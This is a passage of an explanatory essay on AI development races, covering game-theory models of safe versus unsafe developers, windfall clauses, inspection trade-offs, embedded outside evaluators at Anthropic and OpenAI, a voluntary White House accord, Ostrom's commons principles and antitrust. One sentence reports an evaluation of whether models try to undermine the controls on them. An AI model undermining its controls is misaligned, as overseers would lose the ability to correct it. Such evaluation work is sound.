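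Suppose the prize is 10,000, a race takes 100 steps and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers tie after 100 rounds and split the prize, so each averages 50 per round, while an unsafe one finishes in 67 rounds. The table counts only the prize, which is much larger than the other amounts in Han and colleagues' example. Where only one developer is unsafe, the table lists its earnings first.

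| Risk | Both safe | One unsafe, the other safe | Both unsafe | Better for the pair | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50, 50 | 120, 0 | 60, 60 | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 50% | 50, 50 | 75, 0 | 37.5, 37.5 | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| 70% | 50, 50 | 45, 0 | 22.5, 22.5 | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| 90% | 50, 50 | 15, 0 | 7.5, 7.5 | Safe work | Safe work |

Two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones if the risk is below 1 − 1/s, which is one third here. Safe work spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these values the dilemma zone, because developers copy each other's unsafe work even though they would all be better off working safely.

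At a risk of 70%, unsafe work spreads even though a developer with a safe rival does better by staying safe. When half the developers are safe and half are unsafe, safe developers average 25, because they get 50 against each other and nothing against unsafe rivals. Unsafe developers average about 34, so others copy them. This is a stag hunt, so developers who trusted each other to be safe could all stay safe. When the risk is between 33% and 67%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone doesn't help because a developer does better by being unsafe even if its rival is safe.

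Copying a rival's last move makes no difference in a short race. A developer that starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival has fallen half a step behind by the time it responds, and the rival takes the whole prize. Safe developers do even worse in larger races. If 10% of developers are unsafe, a safe developer has a 10% chance of meeting at least one in a race of two but a 34% chance in a race of five, and one unsafe competitor is enough to beat it. Han and colleagues find that adding competitors widens the dilemma zone until safe work no longer spreads at any level of risk.

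### When would regulation do harm?

When the risk is below one third, a rule that forces everyone to be safe lowers developers' average earnings (from 60 to 50 if the risk is 20%). When it is above 78%, the rule changes nothing, because developers are already safe. Han and colleagues therefore recommend regulating a short race only in the dilemma zone, and warn that regulation elsewhere could hold back useful innovation.

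This warning depends on how benefit is measured. "Social welfare" in the model is the developers' average earnings per round, so it leaves out everyone else whom a setback might harm. Two unsafe developers who face a 20% risk win an average of 8,000 between them per race, compared with 10,000 for two safe ones. The unsafe pair earns more per round only because it finishes in two thirds of the time, and the model assumes that the pair could earn just as much elsewhere in each round saved.

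That makes sense for a company that moves from one product to the next, but not for a one-time race to superintelligence. If developers cared about their total winnings, a safe pair would do better than an unsafe pair at any risk above zero. Copying would still spread unsafe work at risks up to 67%. The range in which regulation does harm would disappear, and the dilemma zone would start at zero risk.

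In a very long race, the prize is too distant to matter, and income from current products determines whether safe or unsafe work spreads. In Han and colleagues' example, developers share an income of 4 per round and working safely costs each of them 1, so two safe developers earn 1 each. If customers detect half of all unsafe rounds, safe work spreads whatever the risk. Yet at a risk of 10%, two unsafe developers would earn 1.35 each. Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would be better in such cases. Customers might disagree, because developers would earn the extra money by skipping precautions meant partly to protect customers.

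AI has features of both cases. The possible prize is enormous, but the leading companies already earn billions from their current products and would have a lot to lose if customers caught them being careless.

### Influential companies, penalties and rewards

In the basic model, any developer can compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers in a network where each competes only with its neighbours. A regular grid, in which everyone has four neighbours, hardly changes the results. Unsafe work becomes much rarer in a very unequal network, where a few developers have many connections and most have few.

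Research on cooperation in networks suggests that a well-connected developer influences its neighbours, because it takes part in many races and they see its results and copy it. An unsafe developer soon has unsafe neighbours, which reduces its own earnings, while a safe one prospers as its neighbours become safe. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators might influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few central companies. This conclusion fits the hundreds of firms that build products with AI better than it fits the handful at the frontier, which all compete with each other.

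Developers can also put pressure on each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds safe developers who punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to share research. Punishing a rival slows the punisher too. If the penalty stops the unsafe developer completely, safe work can spread throughout the dilemma zone, even if the punisher has to stop as well. Neither developer then makes progress, but punishers still win prizes when they race each other.

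Rewards work less reliably than penalties. If safe developers reward each other, each giving up 1.5 units of speed to make another 3 units faster, perhaps by lending it staff, they can outcompete unsafe developers at any risk above 44%, compared with 78% without rewards. But safe developers who accept help and give none do better still, so the helpers disappear and unsafe developers can return. In the dilemma zone, penalties usually suppress unsafe work at least as well as rewards do, unless the rewards slow the giver a lot and are very effective.

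Unlike rewards, penalties can also suppress unsafe work where the risk is low and haste would be beneficial. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows the risk, and penalties when it is clearly high. This advice suits a technology whose failures ruin only the company responsible. If a failure could ruin everyone, wrongly tolerating haste would do far more harm than wrongly punishing it, so uncertainty would be a reason for penalties.

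All of these results assume that developers copy success fairly reliably, but the people who played a version of this race in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment didn't behave that way.

### Sharing the winnings

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by companies to give a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. The clause changes what developers can win without restricting how fast they work. Most companies don't expect such profits, so the promise seems cheap when they make it.

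Bova and colleagues add the clause to the 2013 race model. In the earlier example with public capabilities and an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. Without the clause, the race is worth 0.3 to the leader and nothing to the runner-up.

Now suppose both have promised to donate 80% of the prize, and each values a donated prize at 60% of one it keeps. The runner-up benefits from the donations whoever makes them, so it loses much less by coming second and has less reason to gamble. The leader can therefore choose full safety. The race is now worth 0.68 to the leader and 0.48 to the runner-up, so even the company that gives away most of its winnings is better off.

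In the model, companies are more willing to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous, because it then prevents more disasters. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway only loses by signing. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only when every competitor has signed, so that none risks being bound alone. As with the fish farmers' contract, one refusal could then block the arrangement.

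A windfall clause is hard to make believable, because a company that had just won a race for superintelligence might be powerful enough to ignore a court. Companies also change much weaker promises under ordinary commercial pressure. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent, but it abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025. The clause also affects only money, so a government that wanted military power, or a founder who wanted to be first, would have almost as much reason to hurry as before.

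### Why inspection is hard to accept

A promise to slow down is easier to believe if somebody can check it. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rival states keep paying for arms races when they could agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. They answer that inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help the other side attack. Agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reveals cheating without exposing the inspected state to attack.

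One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but obstructed United Nations inspectors for years. Admitting them everywhere might have proved that Iraq was complying, but it would also have revealed much to the United States about Iraq's defences and its leaders' movements. The other cases are the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. Together the three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. They can't show that exposure through inspection is always the main obstacle to an agreement, because a state that expects to win an arms race may not want one at all.

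The risk of inspection depends on what each side needs to measure. Satellite images can show how many submarines are in harbour without revealing where they will patrol. But an inspector who enters a data centre to measure how much training is under way may also learn where the power supply is vulnerable, or how the developer trains its models. Information about weak points is even more sensitive if states rely on threats of sabotage to restrain each other.

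Companies face a milder version of this problem, because their rivals can copy their methods but won't bomb them. An inspector's report might reveal those methods and help a rival to speed up.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh recommend this kind of openness.

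In October, Anthropic began giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally protected documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow cuts, and METR may publicly object to them. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted much more control over what evaluators published.

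Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the models' design from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. The team also works separately from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. These barriers protect secrets, but they also make it harder for one evaluator to compare several companies, and rivals would need such comparisons to check that they were all slowing down.

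A separate METR study, which began before the September pledge, shows the trade-off. In November METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had removed a lot from the published version because some of it was commercially sensitive and he feared "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

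Rivals could still learn from the published study that Anthropic was speeding up, but not how. That is close to what an agreement to slow down would require. The drawback, which McCandlish accepts, is that outsiders can't easily check METR's work. Without an agreement, the finding could also do harm, because a rival that learns Anthropic is accelerating has a reason to accelerate too.

OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

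The evaluators have much narrower access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to staff. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. It can't publish what they say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. OpenAI responds that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

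Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators may investigate. Anthropic has the same weakness to some extent, because it too chooses its evaluators. It compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiner or negotiate what the examiner may see.

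### The accord and the dialogue

Six American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

The accord has had some visible effect since. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both the accord and the company's own earlier pledge as commitments behind its work with METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI likewise says its evaluations support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement does not mention Altman's stronger promise, and suspects that the company is retreating to the weaker one.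 A shared minimum can raise standards at companies that would otherwise have done nothing, but it also lets a company that promised more do only the minimum and still look respectable.

The arrangement between the United States and China requires even less. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September, the American government announced a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement calls the dialogue simply an AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

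A warning channel avoids Coe and Vaynman's trade-off because each government decides what to reveal, which also means it can't catch cheating. It is the sort of small first step that Jervis recommends for building trust, and it could prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. But neither a channel nor a dialogue limits anyone's training or lets anyone inspect a data centre.

### Governing without a ruler

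The people who share a resource can inspect one another without a government. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers had fought over the best spots. They eventually agreed to list the licensed boats and the fishing spots, and to draw lots each September for starting spots. Each boat then moved one spot along every day. Nobody had to pay inspectors, because a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would notice anyone else there.

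Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. The table compares them with the position of AI developers by December 2026.

| Ostrom's condition | AI developers |
|---|---|
| Clear membership | Partly met: six American companies signed the accord, but no Chinese developer did |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Not met for speed: the accord sets no shared limit on training |
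| Members help make the rules | Partly met: companies negotiate terms with evaluators, but smaller developers have little say |
| Monitors answer to the members | Partly met: each company's evaluators deal with that company, not with its rivals |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Not met: breaking the accord carries no penalty |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Partly met: evaluators can contest a company's cuts in public |
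| Government accepts the group's right to organise | Partly met: the White House backs the accord, but antitrust law may forbid a joint slowdown |
| Small groups nested within larger ones | Barely met: the US–China dialogue is a possible start |

The lack of small penalties matters most. In Ostrom's cases, a first offence often brought only a small fine, which reminded the offender that others were watching and reassured everyone else. AI companies face no comparable penalty between a critical news story and a lawsuit such as the one California filed against OpenAI in November.

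In some ways AI developers have an easier task than Ostrom's farmers and fishers. There are few of them, their leaders know each other, and they expect to keep dealing with each other. But people who share a meadow can see the grass getting thinner and change their rules before the next summer, while AI developers might not get a chance to change theirs after a catastrophe.

The people in Ostrom's cases also suffered most of the damage from their own overuse. AI developers could keep every promise to each other and still agree on a pace too dangerous for the public. They could also agree on a slow pace because it was profitable.

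### Is a joint slowdown a cartel?

When leading companies agree to slow down together, they are competitors agreeing to produce less, as cartels do to raise prices. The leaders could keep their positions and continue selling their existing models while newcomers struggled to pay for evaluators and security staff.

American courts are wary of competitors who claim to be restricting competition for safety. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. It held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that the engineers couldn't overrule that decision by agreement among themselves.

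The case also suggests a reply, because Congress can change what it has decided. A law that made every leading developer wait before using a new model, as Amodei proposes, would not be a private agreement, and elected politicians would be accountable for it. The law need not protect the leaders either, because a delay that applied only to the most capable models would let companies behind the frontier catch up, though they couldn't overtake the leaders by going faster than the law allowed.

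The reply fails if the danger is small, because customers would wait longer for better and cheaper products and get little safety in return, whether the companies or Congress imposed the delay. If rushing risks a catastrophe, a delay benefits those same customers and people who never buy AI. The disagreement over cartels is therefore partly about how dangerous the technology is, and companies that profit from a slowdown shouldn't be the only ones to judge that.

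The terms of an agreement can make abuse less likely. A limit on training is easier to defend than a limit on sales, and a limit on prices would have no safety purpose. An expiry date would force the companies to justify the slowdown again. Outside evaluators could also help, because rivals who check each other's compliance directly have to exchange plans, which they would also need to do to run a cartel. An evaluator could report that every company had kept to the limit without telling any of them what the others planned to release.
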